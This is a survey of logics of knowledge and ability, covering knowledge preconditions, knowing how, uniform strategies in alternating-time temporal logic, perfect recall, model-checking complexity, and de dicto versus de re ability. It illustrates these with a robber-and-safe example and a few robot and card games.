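Knowledge preconditions can also follow from a rule that doesn't mention knowledge. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it doesn't pay her. If it paid customers without knowing their balances, it would sooner or later break the rule.

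Moses calls the general claim the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if φ is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then so is the agent's *knowing* φ. A necessary condition here is a statement that is true whenever the agent performs the action, in every course of events the model includes.

To prove this, suppose an agent performs an action without knowing φ. Then φ is false in some situation the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. If the agent performs the action there too, it acts when φ is false, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

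The proof assumes that the agent would do the same thing in both situations. Moses calls an action *conscious* if the agent's local state, meaning the information it can use when choosing, determines whether it performs the action. If an agent follows a fixed rule and can move at every step, all its actions are conscious. The word doesn't imply awareness. Moses applies the principle to jellyfish, which must be able to tell their own flesh from other things if they never sting themselves.

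The principle can fail for actions that aren't conscious. Suppose a disconnected cash machine decides at random whether to pay, but in every course of events the model includes, it happens to pay only customers with enough money. Having enough money is then a necessary condition for payment, but the machine doesn't know that the customer has enough when it pays.

For a similar reason, the principle doesn't imply that a robber must know the code to open the safe. Suppose he decides to type 0 whatever the code is. Typing 0 is a conscious action because it depends only on his decision. Opening the safe is not, because it also depends on the code, so he may open it by luck. The principle does imply that a robber who follows a fixed rule that wouldn't lead him to type a wrong digit under any circumstances types 0 only when he knows that the code is 0. It therefore describes what an agent must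 know to be certain of never acting wrongly, and an agent that accepts some risk of error may need to know less.

People need to know more when they have to act together. Suppose two guards must turn their keys at the same moment, and only if the alarm is off. Moses proves that, if their actions are conscious, it must be common knowledge between them that the alarm is off: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If one guard merely has to act after the other, the second must know that the first knew the alarm had been switched off, provided that guards remember having acted and the alarm stays off.

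### Knowing the next step

Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, define ability without starting from a described plan. They consider every possible strategy. A strategy "can get" the agent to a goal if following it leads to a situation in which the agent knows that the goal is true, and if the agent knows at every step before that which action the strategy assigns next. The agent is able to achieve the goal if there is some strategy that it knows has this property:

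Can(goal) = ∃σ K CanGet(goal, σ)

Here σ ranges over strategies. The agent must always know its next action, but it doesn't need to know its later ones yet.

In one example, there is a treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. The plan "If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2" always leads to the treasure, but an agent that doesn't know where the treasure is can't follow it. If one of the doors has a window, the agent can look through it first. Looking is a sensing action, which gives the agent information without changing anything else. Because the agent can find out which door to take by looking, it is able to reach the treasure from the start.

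A fixed sequence of actions wouldn't be enough. "Look, then go through door 1" leads to the monster if the treasure is behind door 2, and "look, then go through door 2" fails if the treasure is behind door 1. Looking is useful only if the plan branches according to what the agent sees. *Know-How* describes such plans as trees, and gives the example of a sailor who heads for the equator and then sets his sails according to the wind. It first defines a "raw" ability, which requires only that a right choice exists at each branch. A sailor who can't tell where the wind is coming from may have the raw ability to arrive without being able to make the right choice.

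While planning, an agent knows only what kind of thing it will learn. Bacchus and Petrick (1998), in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*, give the example of a program that considers listing the files in a directory. The program knows it will learn the files' names, but it won't know them until it runs the command. Their planning system therefore stores facts the agent knows separately from questions it will be able to answer.

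Bacchus and Petrick also point out that a plan with a branch for every possible observation often becomes too large to write down. If a note might contain any of 10,000 codes, the plan could have 10,000 branches. The plan "Dial the number on the note" avoids this by leaving a space for the number, which works only because the agent would do the same kind of thing with every number. When different observations call for different kinds of action, the agent often has to start acting before it has planned for all of them. Bacchus and Petrick warn that this is risky because an action may make the goal impossible to reach.

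How detailed a plan must be depends on who will carry it out. Lespérance and colleagues compare "smart" and "dumb" executors. Suppose the instructions are "look through the window, choose a door, go through it, and end up at the treasure". A smart executor thinks ahead and chooses the door that leads to the treasure. A dumb executor may choose either door, so it needs the instruction "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2".

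In general, a smart executor knows how to carry out a program if there is some way of making the choices that it knows it can follow to the end. A limited executor knows how only if every way of choosing that it could follow would work. This resembles the requirement in logics of knowing how that a plan be "strongly executable", meaning that it can never get stuck. The limited standard is useful for delegation. If Alice has checked that Bob meets this standard for her instructions, he will succeed as long as he trusts her and follows them, even if he doesn't know that he will.

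The smart executor is an extreme idealisation. Lespérance and colleagues prove that an agent is able to achieve a goal exactly when a smart executor knows how to carry out the program "until you know that the goal is true, choose an action and do it". A smart executor never needs a more detailed plan than this, because it can work out the rest itself, however much computation that takes.

### Loops without a known limit

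Suppose an agent wants to cut down a tree and doesn't know how many chops it will take, but can check after each chop whether the tree is down. Intuitively, it is able to cut the tree down by alternating between checking and chopping until it sees that the tree has fallen. It is also able to do so under the definition given by Lespérance and colleagues, because it always knows whether to check or chop next and knows that some finite number of chops will be enough.

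However, there is no number of chops that the agent knows will be enough. Ability therefore can't mean knowing how to reach the goal within some particular number of steps. That definition, which Lespérance and colleagues considered, wrongly implies that the agent can't cut down the tree.

Earlier theories had trouble with a different kind of loop. The instruction "while true, chop" never ends, so nobody can complete it, and nobody should count as knowing how to. Lespérance and colleagues point out that the rules given by Moore and Morgenstern still allow an agent to count as knowing how. Under Moore's rule for longer plans, an agent can follow the loop if it knows the first step and knows that it will then be able to follow the rest. The rest is the same loop, so assuming that the agent can follow it never contradicts the rule. Lespérance and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the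 strategy to reach a situation where the goal is true.

Ernest Davis had independently reached a very similar account in *Knowledge Preconditions for Plans* (1994), which also distinguishes smart from limited executors. According to Lespérance and colleagues, it seems to handle endless loops correctly, but Davis gives no examples of them and doesn't define the ability to achieve a goal. Lespérance and colleagues also assume that agents always know what they don't know. They need this assumption to prove that an agent is able to achieve a goal exactly when either it knows the goal is already true or there is an action after which it knows it will be able to achieve it. Davis doesn't make the assumption, and Moore rejects it because someone with a false belief usually thinks it is knowledge.

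Lespérance and colleagues conclude that the agent isn't able to cut down the tree if it can't check whether the tree is down, because they require the agent to end up *knowing* that the goal is true. The requirement makes sense if the agent has to know when to stop, or if something else depends on the tree having fallen. It is less convincing when the agent doesn't need to know that it has succeeded. Someone who posts a letter to a reliable address is surely able to get it delivered, even if she never finds out that it arrived.

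### A safe with 10,000 codes

Now suppose that the safe has a four-digit code, and the robber does not know which of the 10,000 possible codes is right. He can try as many as he likes, wrong codes do no harm, and he can see whether the safe is open.

He then has a plan that he knows will work. He types 0000, then 0001, and so on until the safe opens. He always knows what to type next, and he reaches the code within 10,000 attempts, whatever it is. At five seconds per attempt, the plan takes just under fourteen hours at worst and, if all the codes are equally likely, about seven hours on average. So opening the safe is an available option for him even though he doesn't know the code, provided that he has the time.

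If the safe stays open whatever he types afterwards, he can type all 10,000 codes in order without checking the door, and the safe will be open at the end. If a wrong code locks it again, this fixed sequence leaves the safe open only when the correct code is 9999, the last one he types, so he needs a branching plan in which he checks the door after each attempt and stops when it opens.

Suppose instead that the safe locks for good after n wrong attempts. Until he succeeds, he learns only that each code he tried was wrong, so any plan he follows amounts to a list of at most n codes to try in order. If n is less than 10,000, the list omits at least one code, and the plan fails if the right code is not on it. If all codes are equally likely, his best chance of success is then n/10,000.

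| Attempts before the safe locks for good | Best chance of opening it | Does he have a plan he knows will work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No |
| 3 | 0.03% | No |
| 5,000 | 50% | No |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | No |
| 10,000 or more | 100% | Yes |

In every row, the open safe is a reachable outcome and he starts out equally ignorant of the code. The rows differ in how many mistakes he can make before the goal becomes impossible. With 10,000 attempts, each mistake takes a few seconds and rules out one code. With one attempt, a mistake ends his chances. With 9,999, he might fail every time and learn the right code by elimination only when the safe locks for good.

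An agent who can try things and see the results can still lose an option through ignorance if failure is irreversible or there is a deadline. If the guard comes back in an hour, the robber has time for only 720 attempts, which gives him a 7.2% chance. Even when no failure is irreversible, he can lose the option if he can't see what his attempts achieve. This would happen if a wrong code locked the safe again and the vault was too dark for him to see whether the door had opened.

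He can make up for a shortage of attempts by getting information first. Suppose a clerk knows the code and will truthfully answer yes-or-no questions about it. Each question can halve the number of remaining codes, so with q questions and n attempts he has a plan that is certain to work exactly when

2^q × n ≥ 10,000.

With one attempt he needs 14 yes-or-no questions, because 13 can distinguish only 2^13 = 8,192 combinations. With three attempts he needs 12. He has to ask them before he runs out of attempts, because the safe then locks for good and no answer can help him.

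## Which strategies can an agent follow when it cannot tell situations apart?

A robber who tries 10,000 codes in order is following a strategy. Logicians have studied which strategies an agent can follow with limited information mainly by revising alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced this formal language in 1997 for systems whose components act independently, such as computer networks.

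### Strategies in ATL

The central formula of ATL is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ. It means that agent a has a strategy that guarantees γ, whatever everyone else does. The goal γ describes the course of events. It can be X φ (φ is true at the next step), F φ (φ is true now or later) or G φ (φ is true from now on). If out(q, s) is the set of paths that can result when the agent follows strategy s from state q, then:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true at q if and only if a has a strategy s such that γ is true on every path in out(q, s).

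ATL is a logic for agents that see the whole state. In the version Jamroga and Ågotnes use, a strategy is any function that picks, for each state, one of the actions available to the agent there. For a robber who can see the code, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true at *start*, because he can wait for the banker to set the code and then type it.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added the knowledge operator K to ATL and called the result ATEL, with an E for "epistemic". This is the early system mentioned at the start, in which the robber counts as able to open the safe even when he can't see the code. A strategy in ATEL can still be any function from states to actions, including "type whatever the code is", so both ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open and K_r ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open are true.

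The solution is to allow only uniform strategies. Formally, a strategy s for agent a is uniform if, for all states q and q′,

q ~_a q′ implies s(q) = s(q′).

"Type whatever the code is" fails this condition, so if ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ covers only uniform strategies, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is false at *start*.

Uniformity can also remove an agent's ability to prevent something. In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga describe two robots that push a carriage around a loop with positions 0, 1 and 2. The carriage moves forward if only robot 1 pushes, moves back if only robot 2 pushes, and otherwise stays still. Robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 for ever by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2. But if those positions look the same to robot 1, it must do the same thing at both. If it always pushes, the carriage can move forward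 from 0 to 1. If it always waits, robot 2 can push the carriage back from 0 to 2 and then to 1.

A definition of ability must also specify where a uniform strategy has to succeed. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls an ability objective if the strategy succeeds from the current state, and subjective if the same strategy succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. Once the banker has set the code to 0, the robber in the vault has the objective ability to open the safe, because "type 0 in both states" is uniform and would open it. The robber does not have the subjective ability.

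### Agents that always know their own actions

These models require an agent to have the same actions in any two states it can't tell apart. Without this requirement, an agent might have no uniform strategy even though it can act in every state. For example, if the robber could only type 0 in *code 0* and only type 1 in *code 1*, no action would be available to him in both states, so he would have no uniform strategy.

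The requirement has a side effect when an agent gains a new action. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) imagine two robots that have to carry an oxygen tank one step right, from a salon to a patient's room. Both must move in the same direction, but the second robot can only move left. With its temperature sensor, it can recognize the warm balcony but can't distinguish the salon from the patient's room.

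Suppose the second robot gains the action "right", but only outside the patient's room. Since it always knows its own actions, it can now work out that it is in the salon. The first robot still can't tell the salon from the balcony, so they can't be sure of success. They can be sure if the second robot gains "right" only in the salon and the first robot learns of this condition, because then both know where they are.

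The same thing would happen to the robber if he had a whistle that he could blow only when the code was 0. In the model, he would know whether he could blow it, so he would know the code and could open the safe. In reality, he would have to try the whistle first. We can represent this by making "try to blow the whistle" available in both states and having it make a sound in only one. But then the model no longer distinguishes between lacking an action and having one that does nothing. And if an agent has an action but doubts that it does, we can represent this only as doubt about what will happen when it tries.

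### What the agent remembers

Uniformity also creates a problem for the robber with 10,000 codes to try. After each wrong code, the safe is still closed and the keypad looks the same as before. If his strategy depends only on what he sees now, it assigns the same code to all these situations, so he keeps typing that code. To try the codes in order, he has to be able to count his attempts.

Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, treats memory separately from information. An agent may see the whole state or only part of it, and it may base its choices on everything that has happened or only on the current state. A strategy for an agent with perfect recall assigns an action to each history, a finite sequence of states. Bulling and Jamroga, in *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus*, define two histories as indistinguishable if they have the same length and look the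 same to the agent at every step. A uniform strategy must assign the same action to indistinguishable histories.

Histories of different lengths are always distinguishable, so an agent with perfect recall can count its steps even if it sees nothing. The robber can therefore type 0000 at his first attempt, 0001 at his second, and so on.

Remembering an earlier observation can restore an option too. Suppose the code is again 0 or 1, and a note in the hall outside the vault shows which. The robber reads the note, leaves it there and walks into the vault, where both codes look the same to him. The four combinations of information and recall give these results:

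| | Choice depends on the current state | Choice depends on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Robber sees the whole state | He can open the safe | He can open the safe |
| Robber sees only part of it | He can't open the safe | He can open the safe |

In the bottom left case, he must type the same digit in both vault states. In the bottom right case, his histories differ in what he saw in the hall, so he can type 0 after one and 1 after the other. The two cases in the top row do not differ because memory adds nothing in basic ATL for an agent that sees everything, as Jamroga and Ågotnes note.

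Whether something counts as memory or as information depends partly on how we build the model. If the robber takes the note with him, the two vault states look different and he doesn't need to remember anything. A "memoryless" agent can therefore have a memory, as long as its contents are part of the current state.

Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici point out in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities* that the usual definition of perfect recall also restarts the agent's history whenever a new ability is evaluated. This has an odd consequence when one ability is part of another. In the hall, the robber with perfect recall is able to open the safe in two steps. Once he is in the vault, the definition drops what he saw in the hall, so he isn't subjectively able to open the safe in one step. Bulling and colleagues avoid this by evaluating abilities at histories instead of at states.

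This affects practical questions about whether one person can give or deny an ability to another. In one example, a voter can hand a coercer proof of how she voted. An election designer may want to know whether the voter can always stop the coercer from being able to punish her exactly when she disobeys. An analysis that ignored what the coercer had already seen could give the wrong answer.

### Why uniform strategies are hard to find

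Model checking means deciding whether a formula is true at a given state of a given model. If the agent sees everything, a program can do this for ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open by working backwards. It starts with the set of states where the safe is open, then repeatedly adds every state from which some action is certain to lead into the set, until there is nothing to add. It adds *code 0* because typing 0 opens the safe there, and *code 1* because typing 1 does. It then adds *start*, because every action by the banker leads to one of those two states. The program can choose the action for each state separately and never has to revise its choice.

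Under uniformity, the robber can't combine typing 0 in *code 0* with typing 1 in *code 1*. The program gives wrong answers if it adds a group of lookalike states only when a single action works in all of them. Suppose the robber can enter either of two rooms that look the same inside, and that the safe opens with 0 in the left room and with 1 in the right. Neither digit works in both rooms, so the program adds neither room and reports that he can't open a safe. But "go left, then type 0" is a uniform strategy that always works. Typing 0 is right only because he went left, so the program can't settle the later choice before the earlier one.

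This strategy works for a memoryless robber because he is assumed to remember the strategy, even if he forgets which room he entered. Bulling and Jamroga illustrate the assumption with a man in a pub who knows he will get home to his wife, but who will stop knowing this on the way because drink will make him unsure whether she has left him. The usual definition still counts him as able to get back to her. Bulling and Jamroga therefore define a stronger ability, which requires that the agent could work out a successful strategy afresh at every step. A program can build such strategies step by step, which can make them easier to find, at least for small groups.

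To check for the usual kind of ability, a program may have to consider whole strategies. Suppose every state has two actions, and the states form pairs that the agent cannot tell apart. The last column gives the maximum number of checks needed to work backwards if the agent could tell all the states apart, counting one check per action, per state, per round.

| Pairs | States | All strategies | Uniform strategies | Checks when working backwards |
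|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 800 |
| 30 | 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 7,200 |
| 60 | 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 28,800 |

Requiring uniformity leaves far fewer strategies, but the shortcut that avoided listing them no longer works. At a million strategies per second, trying all the uniform ones for 60 pairs would take over 36,000 years. Pilecki and colleagues reduce the work by ignoring choices in states that a strategy never reaches. If a strategy never reaches ten of the pairs, the 1,024 strategies that differ only in those pairs count as one.

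### How hard the problem is in general

Model checking for ATL with perfect information takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula, so the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

A program can also check a given memoryless uniform strategy quickly, by deleting the arrows that the strategy rules out and testing whether every remaining path reaches the goal. Deciding whether any such strategy guarantees the goal is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can verify in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving NP-complete problems.

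A longer formula can contain negated or nested claims about ability, so a program may have to answer several such questions in turn. The full problem is complete for Δ2P, the class of problems a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions. Jamroga and Dix proved this in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, correcting their own earlier claim and confirming what Schobbens had suspected.

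In *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*, Jamroga and Knapik looked for easier cases involving single agents. For memoryless agents, the problem stays Δ2P-complete even if no more than two states ever look alike, as in the table of pairs. It can be solved in polynomial time if the agent can make only a small, fixed number of different observations. With k observations and m actions, there are at most m^k strategies, so a program can try them all.

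With perfect recall, the reverse is true. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if only a small, fixed number of states ever look alike, because a program can then track every set of states that the agent might consider possible. If the agent has just two different observations, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for single agents with perfect recall in general. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

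When the members of a group have perfect recall but imperfect information, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether the group can guarantee a given goal. Alur and colleagues had announced this result, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis, but Dima and Țiplea published the first proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). Their proof uses the classic result that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited tape), whether it will ever halt.

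For any Turing machine, Dima and Țiplea construct a game in which two players try to avoid an error state for ever, while a third player's moves make the game branch. Different branches stand for different cells of the machine's tape. Some neighbouring branches look the same to player 1, who must therefore make the same move in both, and this carries information from one cell towards the next. Other neighbouring branches look the same to player 2, whose moves carry the information the rest of the way. The two players can avoid the error state only by reproducing the machine's computation step by step, which they can do for ever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether they have a winning strategy could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts.

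The construction needs two players who see different things, so it doesn't apply to a robber working alone. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that the problem is also decidable for certain games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone instead approximate perfect recall by giving agents a limited memory and allowing a third answer besides "true" and "false". When their algorithm answers "true" or "false", that answer also holds for perfect recall, but sometimes it gives neither.

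### Results from 2025 and 2026

The results so far assume that the model lists every state. In practice, people usually give a model-checking program a short description that uses variables. A hundred yes-or-no variables can describe 2^100 states, or about 10^30. He et al. proved that with such descriptions, model checking for memoryless uniform strategies is complete for P^NEXP. This class is like Δ2P, except that the questions answered instantly are ones whose "yes" answers may take exponential time to verify. Their result corrects an earlier paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which had placed the problem in NEXP.

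He and colleagues also found that short descriptions can make subjective ability harder to check than objective ability, even when the goal is only one step away. The one-step problem is PSPACE-complete for objective ability, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and P^NEXP-complete for subjective ability. The extra difficulty comes from groups, since each member has to allow for everything the others might be seeing. For a single agent, the one-step question is only whether one action works in all the states it considers possible.

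Uniformity is awkward to check partly because, if the agent has perfect recall, no single run can show that its strategy isn't uniform. Two different histories from the same run have different lengths, so the agent can tell them apart. A violation appears only when the agent acts differently on two runs that look the same to it. Computer scientists call conditions that compare several runs hyperproperties. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) established the first formal connection between hyperproperties and imperfect information in strategy logic, a relative of ATL whose formulas can refer to individual strategies.

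*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose strategies and a model checker to test them, since finding a strategy is often harder than checking one. The system looks for "natural" strategies, which are ordered lists of rules such as "if the light is red, wait", with a limit on the total length of the conditions. The paper also presents a set of 4,211 problems. Using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the system gave the right result in 92% of the cases tested. It handled models with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents.

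The model checker ensures that any strategy the system accepts works, but failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The models also leave out which situations agents can't tell apart, so "If the code is 0, type 0; otherwise type 1" would count as a short natural strategy even for a robber who can't see the code. To exclude it, the conditions in the rules would have to refer only to things the agent can observe.

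## Is it enough to know that some strategy would work?

Suppose the banker has set the safe's code to 0 and left, and the robber is in the vault. "Type 0 whatever the code is" is a uniform strategy, and it would open the safe. The robber knows that either this strategy or "type 1 whatever the code is" will work, but he can't choose to open the safe, because he doesn't know which one will.

Jamroga and Ågotnes use a case like this to argue that limiting agents to uniform strategies isn't enough, and that an account of ability also has to include what the agent knows about those strategies.

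### Four levels of ability

Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, which they take from earlier work by Jamroga and van der Hoek. Let Wins(s, q) mean that if the agent follows strategy s from state q, every path that could result reaches the goal. If q is the actual state, the levels are:

- The agent may happen to behave in a way that succeeds: there is a strategy s, uniform or not, such that Wins(s, q).
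- The agent has an executable winning strategy: there is a uniform strategy s such that Wins(s, q).
- The agent has a winning strategy *de dicto*: for every state q′ that it can't distinguish from q, there is a uniform strategy s such that Wins(s, q′).
- The agent has a winning strategy *de re*: there is a uniform strategy s such that, for every state q′ that it can't distinguish from q, Wins(s, q′).

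Other authors use different names. For a single agent, He and colleagues use "objective ability" for having an executable winning strategy and "subjective ability" for having one *de re*. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) uses "weak uniformity" and "strong uniformity" for the same contrast.

Each level implies all the levels before it. If an agent has a winning strategy *de re*, that one strategy works in every state it considers possible, so it also has a winning strategy *de dicto*. If it has a winning strategy *de dicto*, it has an executable one, because the actual state is among those it considers possible. And an executable winning strategy is a way of behaving that succeeds.

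None of these implications holds in reverse. Before the banker sets the code, "type whatever the code is" describes behaviour that would open the safe, but no uniform strategy is certain to open it. A card game from Jamroga and Ågotnes provides the other two counterexamples. Two robots each receive one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and each sees only its own. Normally the ace beats both other cards and the king beats the queen. Robot A may keep its card or exchange it for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot B may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. Robot A wins if its card then beats robot B's.

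| Robot A's card | Robot B's card | Move that wins whatever robot B does |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | Keep |
| Ace | Queen | Exchange |
| King | Ace | None |
| King | Queen | Keep |
| Queen | Ace | None |
| Queen | King | Exchange |

If robot A holds the ace, it knows that one of its moves is certain to win, but it doesn't know which. It therefore has a winning strategy *de dicto* but not *de re*. If it holds the king and robot B holds the queen, keeping the king is an executable winning strategy. But robot A can't rule out that robot B holds the ace, in which case no move is certain to win. So robot A doesn't know that it has a winning strategy, which means it lacks one even *de dicto*.

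The difference matters if robot A can pay to look at the other card. With the ace, looking always shows it a move that is certain to win, but with the king, it may only learn that there is no such move.

### Gaining an ability by waiting

Treating *de dicto* ability as real ability has an odd consequence, which Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate with the safe. At *start*, where the banker has not yet set the code, the robber has no executable winning strategy. One step later, he has an executable winning strategy whatever the banker did, because "type 0" works from *code 0* and "type 1" works from *code 1*. If ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ covers only uniform strategies and is evaluated from the actual state, then at *start*:

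⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is false

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true

The symbol ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X means that something will be true at the next step whatever anyone does. So the robber gains the ability to open the safe just by waiting.

Putting K in front doesn't help. At *start* the robber doesn't know that he has a winning strategy, since he has none. In the vault he does know it, because he has a winning strategy in *code 0* and one in *code 1*, and K doesn't require them to be the same.

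| Level of ability to open the safe | At *start* | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that may succeed | Yes | Yes |
| Executable winning strategy | No | Yes |
| Winning strategy *de dicto* | No | Yes |
| Winning strategy *de re* | No | No |

The change comes from the order of the quantifiers. At *start*, a single strategy has to work for both codes, whereas in the vault each code may have its own. A planning program that aimed for *de dicto* ability would count waiting as progress, though the robber would be no closer to knowing which digit to type. *De re* ability avoids this because it requires one strategy for both codes at either time.

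### Naming the action

The formula K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open can't express *de re* ability, because ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ doesn't specify what the robber does. Ågotnes (2006), in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, solves this for goals that are one step away by putting the names of actions inside the operator. ⟨⟨type 0⟩⟩X open then means that if the robber types 0, the safe will be open at the next step, whatever anyone else does. If the code is 0:

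| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open | The robber has an action that opens the safe | Yes |
| K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open | He knows that he has such an action | Yes |
| ⟨⟨type 0⟩⟩X open | Typing 0 opens the safe | Yes |
| K_r⟨⟨type 0⟩⟩X open | He knows that typing 0 opens the safe | No |

The robber can open the safe *de re* in one step if there is at least one action that he knows would open it:

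K_r⟨⟨type 0⟩⟩X open ∨ K_r⟨⟨type 1⟩⟩X open

The sign ∨ means "or". This is again the condition ∃d K_r Opens(d), which the robber doesn't meet. Ågotnes notes that, for Moore, being able to achieve a goal by a particular action requires knowing that this action would achieve it.

Named actions also help to state knowledge preconditions correctly. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had suggested that if an agent needs to know ψ to bring about φ, we can write this as ⟨⟨i⟩⟩X φ → K_i ψ, where the arrow means "if … then". For the safe, this would mean that the robber has no action that opens it unless he knows the code. That is false, because he might guess correctly. Ågotnes prefers a formula like this one:

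K_r⟨⟨type 0⟩⟩X open → K_r(the code is 0)

If the robber knows that typing 0 would open the safe, then typing 0 opens it in every state he considers possible, so the code is 0 in all those states.

When an agent has only one step to take, behaviour that may succeed is the same as an executable winning strategy. Only the action in the current state matters, and the agent can make it part of a uniform strategy by assigning the same action to every state that looks the same. With more steps, the two differ, and naming an action is no longer enough. In Ågotnes's logic, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ means that an agent who starts with action a can eventually achieve φ, but it doesn't specify any of the later actions.

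### One strategy for a set of states

Jamroga and Ågotnes deal with longer strategies by evaluating formulas at *sets* of states. If Q is a set of states, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true at Q if and only if a single uniform strategy guarantees γ from every state in Q. They then add an operator for "constructive knowledge", written here as 𝕂. While K checks each state the agent considers possible separately, 𝕂 takes them all together:

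𝕂_a φ is true at q if and only if φ is true at the set of all states q′ with q ~_a q′.

The term "constructive knowledge" comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that to prove that something exists, you have to find or construct an example. Likewise, an agent constructively knows that it can reach a goal only if it can present a strategy that succeeds.

If the code is 0, the robber considers two states possible, *code 0* and *code 1*. K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open requires that each state have some strategy that works from it. "Type 0" works from *code 0* and "type 1" works from *code 1*, so the formula is true. 𝕂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open requires one strategy that works from both states. "Type 0" leads from *code 1* to *jailed*, and "type 1" leads from *code 0* to *jailed*, so the formula is false. If the robber glimpses the code, only *code 0* remains possible for the robber, and "type 0" works from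 it, so the second formula becomes true.

Negation behaves oddly when formulas are evaluated at sets. "The code is 0" is true at a set only if it is true at every state in the set, so at the set containing both *code 0* and *code 1* it is not true and its negation is true. If the code is 0, the formula 𝕂_r ¬(the code is 0) is therefore true, as though the robber constructively knew something false. Jamroga and Ågotnes prevent this by not allowing negation directly after 𝕂. The language loses no expressive power, because 𝕂_r ¬φ is always equivalent to ¬𝕂_r φ, which in this case means only that the robber doesn't constructively know that the code is 0. With this restriction, whatever an agent constructively knows is true.

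One agent can identify a strategy for another to carry out. Suppose an accomplice outside has seen that the code is 0 but can't reach the keypad. She constructively knows that the robber can open the safe, because "type 0" is a strategy he can follow and it works in the only state she considers possible. The robber still can't choose to open it until she tells him what to type.

Jamroga and Ågotnes also apply this to a company that wants to start production but can't tell whether the economy is bad, good for small and medium firms, or dominated by a few large ones. One adviser can recognise only the market dominated by large firms, and another only the bad economy. When conditions are good for small and medium firms, neither adviser can find a strategy sure to succeed. Together they can, because each rules out a condition the other can't. In a bad economy, no strategy is sure to succeed even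 if the advisers share everything they know, because the company can't remember how conditions have changed. But the advisers can tell it to wait a step and then consult them again.

Other logics have variables for strategies, so their formulas show the order of the quantifiers. Belardinelli, in *A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information*, contrasts K_a ∃x φ, where x ranges over strategies, with ∃x K_a φ. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, give a language that can also express whether a strategy is uniform, so we don't have to fix this in advance in the definition of ability.

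Philosophers have another family of logics for agency, based on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". Herzig and Troquard's *Knowing How to Play* (2006) uses one to draw the same distinction. In its example, a blind agent doesn't know whether a lamp is on, and can flip the switch or leave it alone. The agent knows that one of these choices would make sure the lamp is on, but doesn't know which. A second agent can see the lamp but can't reach the switch. If the two share what they know, they can make sure the lamp is on. *Ability and knowledge*, by Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, shows how to translate a logic of knowledge and ability based on states and transitions into a logic of this family.

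### Is certainty too much to ask?

*De re* ability requires a strategy that succeeds in every state the agent considers possible. Taken literally, this means people can do very little. Ågotnes mentions a driver who doesn't know whether her car's battery is flat. Turning the key might not start the car, so she lacks the *de re* ability to start it, even if the battery has failed only once in a thousand mornings. Leaving the flat battery out of the model would restore her ability, but then what she can do would depend on which unlikely events we chose to include.

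One remedy is to require only a sufficient probability of success. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, study a version of ATL with formulas such as ⟨⟨r⟩⟩^≥d γ, which is true when the robber has a uniform strategy that achieves γ with probability at least d, whatever the other agents do. The strategies are memoryless but may be randomized.

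This doesn't solve the robber's problem, because the logic calculates the probability from the actual state. If the code is 0, "type 0" opens the safe with probability 1, so the robber meets even the strictest threshold. He can also still gain an ability by waiting. Suppose the banker picks the code with a fair coin toss. At *start*, no strategy the robber can follow has more than an even chance of success, but one step later he has a strategy that succeeds with probability 1, whichever code came up.

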